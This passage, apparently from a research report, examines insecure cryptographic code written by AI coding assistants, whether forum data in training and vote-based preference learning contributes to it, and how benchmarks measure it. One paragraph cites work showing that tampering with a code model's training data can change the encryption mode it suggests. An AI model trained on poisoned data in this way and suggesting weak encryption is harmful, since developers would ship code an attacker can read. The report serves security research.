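
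Password storage, the part of the task closest to cryptography, showed the largest improvement. Among developers without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those using the free version of Gemini and 20% of those using the paid version. Jost and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies of programming in C. Sandoval and colleagues found at most 10% more security bugs among students with an AI assistant, and Asare and colleagues found that using GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder of two problems.

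The better model probably explains part of the difference from Perry's result. The tasks also differed. The standard way to store a password is to call a function such as bcrypt, while encrypting a string means choosing a mode, a nonce and a way to send the tag. Jost and colleagues also told all participants to pay attention to security, which many developers don't do when they ask for help with an error.

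Perry's experiment therefore no longer supports a general claim that AI assistants make developers' code less secure. It is harder to tell whether the finding about confidence still holds, because Jost and colleagues asked developers about their trust in Gemini and their general security skills, not about how secure they thought their programs were. Several developers described testing and correcting what Gemini gave them, but another said they trusted its code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it.

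Kabir and colleagues watched twelve programmers, eleven of them students, look for errors in GPT-3.5's answers while comparing them with answers from Stack Overflow. The programmers could run the code and search the web, but they still failed to spot a wrong answer 39% of the time. Seven said the clear, logical explanations had helped convince them.

The participants preferred the forum's answer in 65% of comparisons, so good prose alone didn't decide their choices. But when they preferred GPT-3.5's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. That figure is partly due to the choice of questions, since GPT-3.5 had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The questions were also about ordinary programming, where running the code can expose a mistake. A constant IV causes no visible failure, so programmers would probably overlook it more often.

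### From an accepted answer to an endorsement

No published study appears to have followed the whole sequence in which a model learns from a flawed accepted answer to write CBC without a MAC, describes the code as secure, and a developer believes it. The sequence is an inference from experiments on its separate parts, which used different models, programming languages and flaws, so multiplying their percentages would not give a meaningful estimate of how often it happens.

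The closest thing to a direct test is the example from Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi in which ChatGPT assessed client-server code from an accepted answer and kept suggesting CBC. It is a single case, and it doesn't show where ChatGPT learned to prefer CBC.

Researchers could test much of the sequence with fairly little effort. They could take accepted answers with known encryption flaws and ask current models whether the code is safe for sending data to a server, sometimes mentioning the votes and the accepted mark. They could then ask developers who read the replies whether they would use the code. This would measure how often models call flawed forum code safe and how often developers believe them, but not whether the models learned the flaw from the forum.

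## Whether the flaws come from forum data

A model can pick up encryption advice from Stack Overflow even if the user never pastes any in. Developers put forum pages into the pretraining data, buy licences to use them, and let the trained model search them. They have also used readers' votes to teach models which answers people prefer. Companies and researchers have documented all four routes, but it is much harder to show that a particular flaw came through one of them.

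### Forum pages in pretraining data

*The Pile* (2021), an early public collection of training text, combined 825 GiB from 22 sources, including 32 GiB from the Stack Exchange network. One pass through the collection includes the Stack Exchange pages twice, which raises their share of the training text to 5.1%.

Meta relied on the network less for its first LLaMA models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that 2% of the training text came from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, 4.5% from GitHub and 82% from two large collections of web pages. The bigger models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so about 28 billion came from Stack Exchange. The researchers removed the formatting and sorted the answers to each question by score, highest first. They do not mention accepted-answer marks or comments.

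Newer collections treat the same pages differently. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) combines each question, its answers and all the comments into one document, with the accepted answer first and the rest ordered by votes. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes the same order and lets users of the data leave the comments out. For *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), researchers downloaded 60.5 million posts and kept the title and body of every post without a negative score. The data for the model *daVinci-LLM* (2026) covers 364 Stack Exchange communities.

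These choices determine which warnings reach the model. A collection that includes comments keeps both the objections and the later secure answer from the 2011 page that recommends DES, while one with only titles and bodies keeps the DES code without the objections. Dropping posts with negative scores would rarely help, because the insecure answers in Chen and colleagues' sample had an average score of 14.

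The order of the answers may also matter, because a model learns to predict each piece of text from what comes before it. If the accepted answer always comes first, it directly follows the question, while a later, secure answer follows another solution. A user's request looks like a question with no answers yet, so the model's reply may resemble accepted answers more than later corrections. This is an inference from how prediction works, not a measured effect.

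Encryption is a rare subject. Firouzi and Ghafari found 3,426 Java posts that choose a cipher, on a site with about 24 million questions, or roughly one in 7,000. The forum's share of all the training data, such as 2% or 5.1%, is therefore a poor guide to its share of the encryption examples, which would be more useful to know.

### Licensed posts

Until July 2024, Stack Exchange regularly published complete copies of its sites on the Internet Archive. Since then, according to Kandpal and colleagues, logged-in users have had to download each site separately, and many questions are missing from the new files. Volunteers still upload copies, and the company now also sells access.

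Google was the first to buy Stack Overflow's data for AI, as Kelly reports in *Google’s Strategic Partnership with Stack Overflow*. The agreement let Google's cloud division use the questions and answers in its Gemini assistant. In May 2024, OpenAI announced in *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* that it would use the forum's content and feedback to improve its models and show answers in ChatGPT with attribution. The announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI trains on the posts, uses them for testing, or both.

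Stack Overflow is more explicit, offering its public posts on its product page to "train and fine-tune large language models", together with feedback signals from users and moderators. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the podcast MLOps Community that OpenAI, Google and the AI labs "officially license our data". In October 2026, the company was still advertising the service as "decades of verified, technical knowledge" in a banner above its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). For encryption, "verified" overstates the reliability of the answers, since 45% of the accepted answers in Chen and colleagues' sample were insecure.

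Stack Overflow has also published tests in which training on its data changed models' answers. After additional training on the forum, the open model MPT 30B gave "perfect" answers to 31.5% of a set of technical questions, compared with 14.1% for a version without it. For the coding model Code Llama, the share rose from 37.4% to 55.3%. But the reference answers came partly from Stack Exchange, so a model could have scored higher just by writing more like the forum.

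Another result on the same page avoids that problem because it uses standard programming tests. InCoder, an early coding model, solved 5% of one set of problems when trained without Stack Overflow data and 9% when trained with it. On a second set, the share rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. The tests only checked whether the programs worked. Repeating the comparison and also counting constant IVs and missing MACs would come much closer to showing what Stack Overflow contributes to insecure encryption.

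### Answers that models look up

With retrieval, a forum answer can influence a model even after training. Code with a constant IV reaches the model just as if the developer had pasted it in, though the search may also return critical comments or a better answer.

Stack Overflow now offers a shared collection of solutions that coding agents can search and add to, as Tech Times describes in *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). According to the article, several agents verify new entries, and links to human users' reputations help keep out deliberately harmful ones. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that developers created new agents on the service at up to ten times the earlier rate after a ChatGPT plugin appeared.

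Whether this would stop a flawed encryption answer depends on what the agents check. If they only check that decryption recovers the original text, they will all approve a constant IV.

Searches of Stack Overflow will mostly return old pages. The company promises its licensees newly created, up-to-date knowledge, but KIberblick counted only 4,166 new questions in December 2025, down from 17,915 a year earlier. A well-designed search can still rank recent documentation from other sources above those pages.

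Retrieval is also the easiest route to trace because, unlike pretraining, it can leave a record of the pages the assistant opened. With that record, an investigator can compare the assistant's code with those pages line by line, and then ask the same question with search turned off.

### Votes as a training signal

The forum's judgement can enter a model most directly through users' votes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used these votes to train preference models at Anthropic. Given two answers, a preference model predicts which one people would prefer. Developers can then use its ratings to train an assistant.

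The researchers gave every Stack Exchange answer a score:

s = round(log₂(1 + v)) + a

Here v is the number of upvotes, and a is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 if not. An answer with a negative number of upvotes scores −1, so v must be upvotes minus downvotes. Because of the logarithm, each additional point requires about twice as many votes. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as better. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs, about 70% of their combined data. The rest came from Reddit and Wikipedia.

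Suppose the developer whose Java program stopped with the error "Parameters missing" accepts the reply with the constant IV. That reply collects 31 votes, while the reply with a random IV and a MAC gets 7.

| Reply | Votes | log₂(1 + v) | Accepted | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant IV | 31 | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| Random IV and a MAC | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

From this pair, the preference model learns that the answer with the constant IV is better. Askell and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the higher-scoring text, so it would learn to write the insecure reply as well as prefer it. The training text contained only the question and the answer, so it would have omitted any comment pointing out the flaw.

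The secure reply would need at least 90 votes, nearly three times as many as the accepted reply, to outscore it. With 45 to 89 votes, the two would tie at 6 and the rule would not make a pair from them.

Votes and acceptance barely separated secure from insecure answers in Chen and colleagues' sample, so the rule may not systematically favour insecure code. However, they compared answers across many questions, not competing answers to the same question. If the same holds for competing answers, the insecure one is preferred about as often as the secure one, and the model would learn from the votes what popular answers look like but almost nothing about security. A later stage of training would have to teach it to write secure code.

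Askell and colleagues intended the forum pairs as a warm-up before training on a much smaller set of human comparisons. The warm-up made that later training more efficient, at least for models with more than about a billion parameters. They tested this on summaries, common sense and ethics, not on encryption code. They also found that learning the forum's exact ranking could hinder the later training, apparently because the model had to unlearn it. A simpler "good or bad" label worked better, by 5 percentage points on average with 500 human comparisons and 2 points with 5,000.

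Raters who know cryptography could therefore probably correct a preference learned from the votes, if they saw enough encryption answers. The paper is five years old and doesn't show how any current assistant learns its preferences. But Stack Overflow's licence includes users' feedback, so an AI company could buy the data to do the same today.

### Experiments on where insecure code comes from

OpenAI tested early on whether a model trained on public code repeats its cryptographic mistakes. In a test described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, researchers gave Codex models five prompts for creating keys or setting up encryption in Python. They collected about 30,000 programs and counted only two faults:

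- AES in ECB mode.
- RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. (RSA is a cipher with one key for encrypting and another for decrypting.)

Models of various sizes often made these mistakes. The larger ones were not clearly better, though the largest had only about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers note that they probably underestimated the problem, because some insecure programs, such as one that used CBC without a MAC, would have passed.

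OpenAI turned general GPT models into Codex by training them on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. This stage included no forum pages. The researchers were surprised that starting from a general language model gave no better results than starting from an untrained one, though training went faster. They measured this on ordinary programming problems, but it suggests that Codex got most of its coding ability, and probably most of its coding habits, from GitHub.

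The experiment doesn't completely rule out the forum as a source of the flaws. The GPT models had already trained on web text, which may have included Stack Overflow pages. Programmers had also been copying forum code into GitHub projects for years, as Bai and colleagues' survey shows, so Codex could have learned a forum user's mistake from a GitHub file.

In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) directly examined the quality of cryptographic code on GitHub by studying which library functions programs call and in what order. A program can name a good cipher and still be insecure because it leaves out a step, such as creating a random salt before making a key from a password.

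They collected 213 such sequences by hand from 42 open-source Java projects and checked them against rules written by experts. In one example, the program set up an initialization vector without making it random and never called the function that completes the encryption. They sorted the mistakes into six categories, corrected the faulty sequences, and used the data to adapt DeepAPI, an older system that predicts a sequence of calls from a short description. They conclude that developers of such tools must filter incorrect sequences, as well as bad settings such as ECB, out of GitHub code before training on it.

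The rules were strict enough to require programs to clear a password from memory after use, which matters less than a missing MAC. But other studies that Tony and colleagues summarise also found frequent misuse outside the forum. Egele and colleagues found at least one mistake in 88% of 11,748 Android apps, and Hazhirpasand and colleagues found at least one in 72% of the GitHub projects they analysed. More experienced programmers did no better. These findings show that a model could learn plenty of bad cryptography without a forum. The percentages aren't comparable with the 92% of flawed Java posts on Stack Overflow, because an app or a project contains far more code than a post.

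The clearest evidence that training can cause such flaws comes from deliberately altered data. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone who tampers with the training data of a code-completion tool can change which encryption mode it suggests. Because the change was deliberate, the experiment establishes cause and effect, which a resemblance between a model's answer and a forum page cannot do. It doesn't establish how much ordinary, well-meant forum answers contribute. Those answers make up a tiny part of the data and compete with correct examples from documentation and other projects.

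### Other sources of the same code

GitHub is the most plausible source of the flaws other than the forum. LLaMA's training text had more than twice as much from GitHub as from Stack Exchange. Touvron and colleagues removed duplicate GitHub files only if they were exact copies, so an encryption function pasted into a thousand otherwise different files would stay in the data a thousand times. The model may then be trained on far more copies of the function from GitHub than from the forum page where it first appeared.

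Tutorials and official examples are another source. The web pages that made up 82% of LLaMA's data presumably included many of them. The Stack v2, a large collection for training coding models, contains software documentation as well as GitHub code, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). Documentation is often more careful than a forum answer, but the .NET examples with CBC and Java's default of ECB are exceptions. A model that has learned Java's shortest working call from the official manual will also use ECB.

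Newer models also learn from text that other models wrote. The data for *daVinci-LLM* includes about 171 billion tokens of synthetic code and explanations. The filters include a syntax check for Python code, which a program with a constant IV passes. An older model could have learned the constant IV from Stack Overflow and passed it on through synthetic data. Removing every forum page from the new model's data would then not remove the flaw.

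Some flaws may come more from the request than from any source. A user who asks for "a function that encrypts a string" hasn't mentioned a server, an attacker or a need to detect changes. GPT-3.5 often wrote better code when Firouzi and Ghafari added the word "secure" to the request, so its training data had supplied both versions, and the less specific request led to the worse one.

### What share belongs to Q&A sites

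The evidence doesn't support any estimate of the percentage of flaws that come from forum data. Stack Exchange supplied 2% of LLaMA's training data, which is 31% of the 6.5% that Stack Exchange and GitHub supplied together. Using that 31% as an estimate would assume that encryption code is equally common in both sources, and it would ignore the other web pages in the data. It would also assume that a model learns the same amount from every token, although a model may learn more from a forum page that explains its code than from a file without comments.

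Comparisons between models' answers and forum answers, such as Hamer and colleagues', don't show what share of the flaws come from forum data either, because a model could have learned a flaw from a forum page other than the one its answer was compared with. The gap in warning rates that Sajadi and colleagues found concerns where the warnings come from, not where the insecure code comes from.

The likely source differs from flaw to flaw. ECB and short RSA keys are common enough on GitHub that Codex could have learned them there. Forum answers are probably not the main source of hard-coded secrets, since Rashidi's check found such secrets only in the models' programs. CBC without a MAC appears in forum answers, GitHub code and the official examples, so there is no good reason to single out one of them.

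The forum may have had more influence on the form of the answers. Few other sources contain millions of examples of someone posting broken code and someone else replying with a fix. Kandpal and colleagues include online discussions partly because these can help models answer questions and follow a conversation. A model that learned how to help from such pages could have learned to fix the error and leave the surrounding insecure code alone, even in programs it has never seen. This would fit GPT-3.5's behaviour, but so would an instruction to do only what the user asks.

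Researchers can also try to trace individual answers to their sources by searching an open training collection, such as The Stack v2, for the exact lines a model writes. A distinctive match, such as the comment "use only first 128 bit" from the page with Perez's question, would be decent evidence that the code began on the forum, but it wouldn't show whether the model learned it there or from a copy on GitHub.

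Other methods estimate how much a prediction would change if a given document had been missing from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues called this an active area of research in 2025. These methods suit rare facts better than common code. If a thousand documents contain the same constant IV, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears harmless even if together they are the sole cause of the flaw.

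### An experiment that could settle it

To measure the forum's contribution, researchers would have to change only the forum's code. They could train four otherwise identical models, correcting the insecure encryption code from Stack Exchange for one, from GitHub for another, from both for a third, and from neither for the fourth.

Correcting the insecure code on the forum pages is a better test than deleting the pages. Deletion would also remove warnings and secure answers, so a model might get worse for lack of good advice, which would make the forum look less harmful than it is. The researchers would fix each constant IV, missing MAC or call to ECB, keep the code about the same length, and change the surrounding text only where it described the old code.

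Each model would then get the same short requests, without any code, for programs that encrypt data and send it to a server. That rules out carry-over and makes it clear that CBC needs a MAC. Suppose the shares of insecure programs came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | GitHub code original | GitHub code corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forum code original | 40% | 22% |
| Forum code corrected | 34% | 18% |

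Correcting the forum's code would lower the rate from 40% to 34%, preventing 15% of the insecure programs. Correcting GitHub's code would prevent 45% of them. With both corrected, 18% of the programs would still be insecure because of tutorials, synthetic text or the models' own mistakes.

The forum's effect would be 6 points with the original GitHub code and 4 points with the corrected code. Even a perfect experiment might therefore not give a single figure for the share of flaws that come from Q&A sites, since the effect of one source depends on what the others contain. Forum snippets copied into GitHub projects would also count as GitHub code. To find out how much began on the forum, the researchers would need to train another model on data in which they had also corrected every GitHub copy newer than its forum original. Even then, some forum posts and their matching GitHub code would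 both come from the same tutorial.

A second comparison could test the effect of the votes. The researchers would tune two copies of one of the finished models, one with the vote-based scores and the other with cryptographers' rankings of the same pairs of answers. If the first copy wrote or approved more insecure code, the difference would be due to the rankings, because both copies would be tuned on the same answers.

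A well-funded laboratory could run the main experiment. Kandpal and colleagues have published the data and code they used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Meta needed about 21 days on 2,048 processors to train its largest LLaMA model, and training four 7-billion-parameter models would take roughly 30% of that computing. But encryption is so rare in the data that small differences between models could come from chance in the training. The researchers would therefore have to train each version several times and test thousands of programs.

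A version that needs less compute would briefly fine-tune two copies of a finished model, one on the forum's original encryption pages and the other on corrected pages. Comparing the copies would show how flawed forum pages can affect a model that has just seen them, but not how they affected it when they were mixed with millions of other pages in the original training.

The full experiment's results would also apply only to the models tested. A current commercial model learns from different data and goes through much more tuning, and its developer usually doesn't publish the details. The developer would have to run the comparison itself to find out how much of the model's insecure advice comes from Stack Overflow.

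## How often recent models misuse cryptography

Researchers can count the flaws in a model's code without knowing where the model learned them. In September 2023, Mousavi and colleagues made an early large count of flaws in GPT-4's code. They wrote 48 short tasks for five Java security libraries, covering uses such as encryption, TLS connections and fingerprint login. The tasks described what the program should do and didn't ask for secure code.

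GPT-4 answered each task 30 times. Of the 1,440 answers, 946 compiled and used the right library. The researchers checked the cryptography and TLS programs with CryptoGuard, a scanner for Java cryptography, and then by hand, because the scanner had found only 49% of known misuses in an earlier trial. In all, 68.3% of the 946 programs had at least one misuse. The rate was 62% for Java's standard cryptographic library, but it varied enormously from task to task:

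| Task | Programs with misuse |
|---|---:|
| Generating random numbers | 3% |
| Hashing | 19% |
| Encryption with a public key | 24% |
| Encryption with a single secret key | 100% |
| Storing keys and passwords | 100% |

Hashing mostly requires one good choice, the algorithm. Encrypting text with AES requires choosing a key, a mode and usually an IV, and a bad choice for any one of them counts as misuse.

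GPT-4 sometimes used MD5 while recommending a better hash function in the accompanying text. The researchers still counted these programs as misuse because they judged only the code. This method reflects the risk to developers who copy the code without reading the explanation, but it overstates the risk to those who read both.

Mousavi and colleagues point out that 62% is close to the rate in open-source Java projects, where an average of 2.5 out of 3.9 uses of the library (64%) were faulty. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 64% is a share of individual uses, while the 62% is a share of whole programs, each of which may use the library several times.

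GPT-4's rate works out to about 66% for the cryptography and TLS tasks combined. On largely the same test, *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of 36.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and 58.5% for Llama 3.3.

### One task in three wordings

CIPHER, the benchmark by Manolov and colleagues, has 150 tasks that involve writing cryptographic code in Python, such as encrypting a message and storing it. Each task comes in three wordings. The neutral wording specifies production-ready code without mentioning security. The insecure wording adds a plausible but bad instruction, such as disabling certificate checks for compatibility. The secure wording spells out good practice, such as using authenticated encryption and a fresh nonce.

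Seven models each answered the 450 requests five times, which gave 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in total. The first four columns of numbers show the share of programs with at least one flaw.

| Model | Insecure wording | Neutral | Secure | All | Flaws per program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 0.96 |
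| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% | 1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 1.46 |
| All models | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | | |

Missing or faulty authentication was the most common problem, followed by mistakes with IVs and keys.

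The wording made surprisingly little difference to the overall rate of flawed programs. According to Manolov and colleagues, the secure wording often removed the flaw it warned against, but the program still had another one. For example, a program that no longer has a hard-coded key but still lacks authentication counts as flawed.

They chose this measure because an attacker needs only one flaw. That is a fair standard for code that nobody will review, but it counts a key in the source code the same as a password that stays in memory too long. GPT-4o, which judged the programs, also rated each flaw as low, medium or high in severity, but the rates in the table don't reflect those ratings.

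### Why a small model scored best

Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest rate of misuse, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models in late 2025, had the highest. GPT-5.1 Codex did worse when asked for secure code than when encouraged to write flawed code. Both results suggest that CIPHER measures more than how well a model understands cryptography.

Longer programs could explain why some models' code has more flaws. Suppose two models are asked to encrypt a message. One returns a ten-line function that uses AES-GCM with a key from the caller. The other returns the same function and adds a password option, a key file and a log. The encryption is equally good in both. But CIPHER's list of 58 flaws includes unencrypted keys on disk, secrets in logs and passwords that stay in memory longer than necessary. The second program's extra features could introduce any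 of these flaws, none of which apply to the first program.

Manolov and colleagues found that Claude's programs had twice as many flaws on average as Qwen's. They don't report how long the programs were, so it's unclear whether Claude's also had more flaws per line. If Claude's programs were twice as long, the rates would be equal.

A test of general security supports this explanation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that, among thirteen models, those that solved more programming problems had far fewer security issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.97). Counting issues per line favours models that write more code, which is the opposite of CIPHER's bias.

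Program length can't fully explain this, though. CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 7B are about as small as Qwen, yet more of their programs had flaws than of GPT-5.1's. If small models did well just because they write short programs, these two should have done well too.

Some of Qwen's good score may come from code that doesn't work. CIPHER doesn't run the programs, and GPT-4o is allowed to report a flaw only if it can cite the lines that show it, so an unfinished program without such lines counts as free of flaws. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen model in *Many Repairs, One Direction* while developing CrypSteer, a method for steering models towards safer code. About 20% of the model's Python programs failed basic checks, such as whether the code could be parsed and whether its cryptographic steps were connected.

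CIPHER is good evidence that all seven models often wrote flawed code when they had one attempt, but it isn't reliable for judging which model is safest.

### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o judged each program several times, and the majority verdict counted. It was sensibly instructed to ignore comments and reassuring variable names such as "secure_key". According to the same instructions, it would receive only the code and the list of flaws. CIPHER's rules make an exception for requests that assign authentication to another part of the system, but GPT-4o couldn't apply that exception without seeing the request.

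Manolov and colleagues audited 210 of the judged programs by hand. About 87% of the flaws that GPT-4o reported were real, and it found about 85% of the real ones. False alarms and missed flaws therefore almost cancel out. If these shares also held for whole programs, correcting for them would raise the neutral rate from 74% to about 76%, so GPT-4o's mistakes probably don't explain why the rates are so high.

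The audit is less helpful for the ranking. The paper describes the 210 programs as 9.33% of the total, but that is their share of one model's 2,250 programs. They are only 1.3% of all 15,750. The researchers argue that the judge's errors affect all models alike, but they would need separate error rates for each model to show this. For example, GPT-4o might raise more false alarms on longer programs. The paper also acknowledges that GPT-4o might share blind spots with other OpenAI models.

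### Authenticated encryption in Rust

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) examined 240 programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder in Rust, a language with a strict compiler. The four differently worded prompts specified either AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, both forms of authenticated encryption, so the models didn't have to choose a secure mode themselves.

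Only 56 programs compiled (23.3%), and the researchers' own scanner found flaws in 32 of those (57%). All 32 had the same medium-severity flaw, which was calling Rust's "unwrap" function on the result of a cryptographic operation. If the operation fails, as it does when someone sends a message with a wrong tag, the program crashes instead of returning an error. An attacker could use this to shut down a server, but not to read or change a message. The flaw does little harm in a short demonstration program.

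Two of the 56 programs (3.6%) also had a critical flaw. One had its key in the source code. The other created a random nonce and used it to encrypt the same text twice. This revealed little because the text was the same, but reusing a nonce for two different messages would be dangerous. The prompt for this program had first asked the model to name the method's most critical security requirement and to explain how to generate nonces.

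The researchers found only two critical flaws, so their estimate of the true rate is wide, from 1% to 12%. Their scanner may also have missed some flaws, since it missed 4 of 18 known ones in a trial. CodeQL, the general scanner that Hamer and colleagues used on Java code, did worse: it missed both critical flaws, and its only two alarms were false.

The 240 programs are also less informative than their number suggests, because they are not all independent tests. Elsayed and colleagues collected ten programs for each combination of model, encryption method and prompt, but they set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

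The researchers attribute 41% of the compilation failures to calls to functions that don't exist, and give "generate_nonce()" as an example. But they recommend a function with that name in one of their own prompts, and the program with the repeated nonce calls it successfully, so some models may have called a real function incorrectly. Developers can at least see from a compilation error that something is wrong, whereas a repeated nonce gives them no such warning.

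Naming authenticated encryption in the request seems to have avoided the worst results. In Mousavi's test, every program for general symmetric encryption misused cryptography, often by using ECB. The comparison is loose because the languages, models and rules all differed, and three quarters of the Rust programs never ran.

### The same program under different rules

The Rust study's 57% would drop to 3.6% if the study counted only critical flaws. Other studies' results can change just as much depending on their rules for CBC and key derivation.

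| Study | CBC with a random IV but no MAC | Fewest iterations allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| Mousavi and colleagues | Accepted | 1,000 |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Violation | 1,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, CrypSteer | Secure | 1,000 |
| Manolov and colleagues, CIPHER | Flaw, with the exception for authentication elsewhere | No number given |

Suppose the developer with the Java application switches to a random IV and derives the key from the user's password with a random salt and 1,000 iterations, but still uses CBC without a MAC. Her program would pass under both Mousavi's rules and CrypSteer's. Firouzi and Ghafari would count one violation, for CBC. A Python version would fail CIPHER for missing authentication, and perhaps also for the low iteration count.

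Firouzi and Ghafari are stricter about which hash function a key derivation function uses. Of the 270 forum posts that broke their rule against weak key derivation, 197 used PBKDF2 with SHA-1. Known attacks on SHA-1 can find two inputs with the same output, but they don't help anyone guess a password. A program that uses SHA-1 with a million iterations would break their rules, while one that uses SHA-256 with 1,000 iterations would pass, even though each guess takes several hundred times more computation against the first.

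CrypSteer's rules also don't cover repeated GCM nonces, which are a serious mistake. They forbid a predictable IV in CBC mode but accept GCM as a secure mode. If the developer had a sound key but kept her constant IV, switching from CBC to GCM would change her program from insecure to secure under these rules, even though it would make her data less secret.

Even under such lenient rules, small models often fail. Before any steering, the five open models in the CrypSteer study chose an accepted encryption mode in 47% to 73% of their answers and avoided hard-coded passwords in only 14% to 37%.

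### How a benchmark preserves old advice

Researchers often reuse each other's rules. For CrypSteer in 2026, Lu and colleagues adopted Mousavi's rules, including a minimum for key derivation that dates from 2000.

Old rules are worth keeping because researchers can compare GPT-5.5's rate with GPT-4's only if they use the same criteria for both. But old rules do harm when developers use the benchmark to improve a model, because the model then learns the benchmark's definition of secure.

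CrypSteer's data consists of 48,000 pairs of programs, each a secure and an insecure version of the same code. In 4,800 pairs, the insecure program uses ECB and the "secure" one uses CBC. In another 4,800, both programs use CBC and only the IV differs. In the key derivation pairs, one version uses 100 iterations and the other 100,000, so even the better version uses only a sixth of the number OWASP recommends.

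These examples still steer a model towards better code, since CBC with a random IV leaks less than ECB. But a model that moves from ECB to CBC gets the same score as one that moves to GCM. The benchmark therefore gives model developers no reason to prefer authenticated encryption, and they may report that a model has become more secure while its code still leaves out the MAC.

Researchers could prevent this by scoring each program twice, once under the old rules for comparison with earlier models and once under current advice. That would take little extra work if they published the programs along with the percentages. They would also need to check the new rules for gaps, such as failing to catch a repeated GCM nonce.

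### The newest models and coding agents

In the Java, Python and Rust tests, the models could not run or revise their programs, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. No published cryptography benchmark appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence on recent models comes from general security tests, which run each program and attack it.

de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared 32 models from seven families, including three generations of each family's main model. The models completed 119 small tasks in five programming languages, and the requests didn't mention security. In every family, the newest main model wrote more programs that both worked and resisted the attack than the oldest one did.

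Every model family still produced some insecure code. About 30% of GPT-4o's programs worked but were insecure, compared with 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The figure was still 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It wrote many more secure programs than its 2024 predecessor, but its share of working programs rose by almost as much as its share of secure ones.

Upgrading to a newer model can also reduce security. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 kinds of weakness the researchers examined most closely.

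One weakness the test covers is close to cryptographic misuse. A program has to verify the signature on a token, which is data that can prove who a user is. The program should accept only the signature algorithm its developer chose. Although many programs checked the signature with the right key, they accepted any of several algorithms. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C were insecure, compared with 4% in Python.

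The models handled signatures better in Python because of the library's design, not because they understood signatures better. The library requires a program to name an algorithm before it can read a token, so nearly every program named one. Java's default makes encryption less secure, because a program that doesn't choose a mode gets ECB.

The signature results combine all 32 models, and some weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks. The proprietary models improved on signature checks from one generation to the next, while the open-weight models made no comparable progress.

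*Beyond Passing Tests* found that, on the same set of tasks, the best proprietary models of October 2026 produced working and secure code on the first attempt 73% to 75% of the time. The gap between working and secure code was much larger on SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents. Every leading model's pass rate there was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

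Agents can run their code and fix what fails, but this catches a security flaw only if a test makes the flaw visible. The usual check, that decryption undoes encryption, isn't enough. Two other tests would help:

- Change one bit of the ciphertext and check that decryption returns an error.
- Encrypt the same message twice and check that the ciphertexts differ.

The first test would have exposed the missing MAC in the developer's program, and the second would have exposed her constant IV. An agent could write both in a few lines, but nobody appears to have measured how often agents write such tests without being told to. CIPHER's rates of 56% to 89% describe single answers from particular models, and an agent with good tests might do much better.

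### Flaws in published software

In all of these tests, models wrote programs for researchers, who did not plan to use them. Fu and colleagues studied code from GitHub projects that developers had written with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to the summary by Mousavi and colleagues, 36% of the snippets had security weaknesses, of 42 kinds. De Moura and colleagues cite research showing that developers merge code from ChatGPT into open-source projects.

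Developers therefore do miss insecure code from AI assistants, and some of it ends up in public projects. But the 36% figure covers every kind of security weakness, so it can't be used as the rate of encryption mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the same developers would have written safer code themselves. Some of the GitHub projects may be student exercises that nobody else runs.

No published study appears to have traced an encryption failure in shipped software to a model's suggestion. Finished code rarely records who or what wrote each line. Fischer and colleagues could search Android apps for forum code because the snippets had fixed text. A model may write a slightly different program each time, so there is much less fixed text to search for.

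A software company could learn more from its own records by matching its coding assistant's logs against the encryption code in its releases and asking cryptographers which flaws had survived review. It would also need to examine encryption code that the same teams wrote without the assistant. Otherwise, it would learn how many flaws the assistant had introduced, but not whether the teams would have introduced fewer without it.

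## What reduces insecure suggestions

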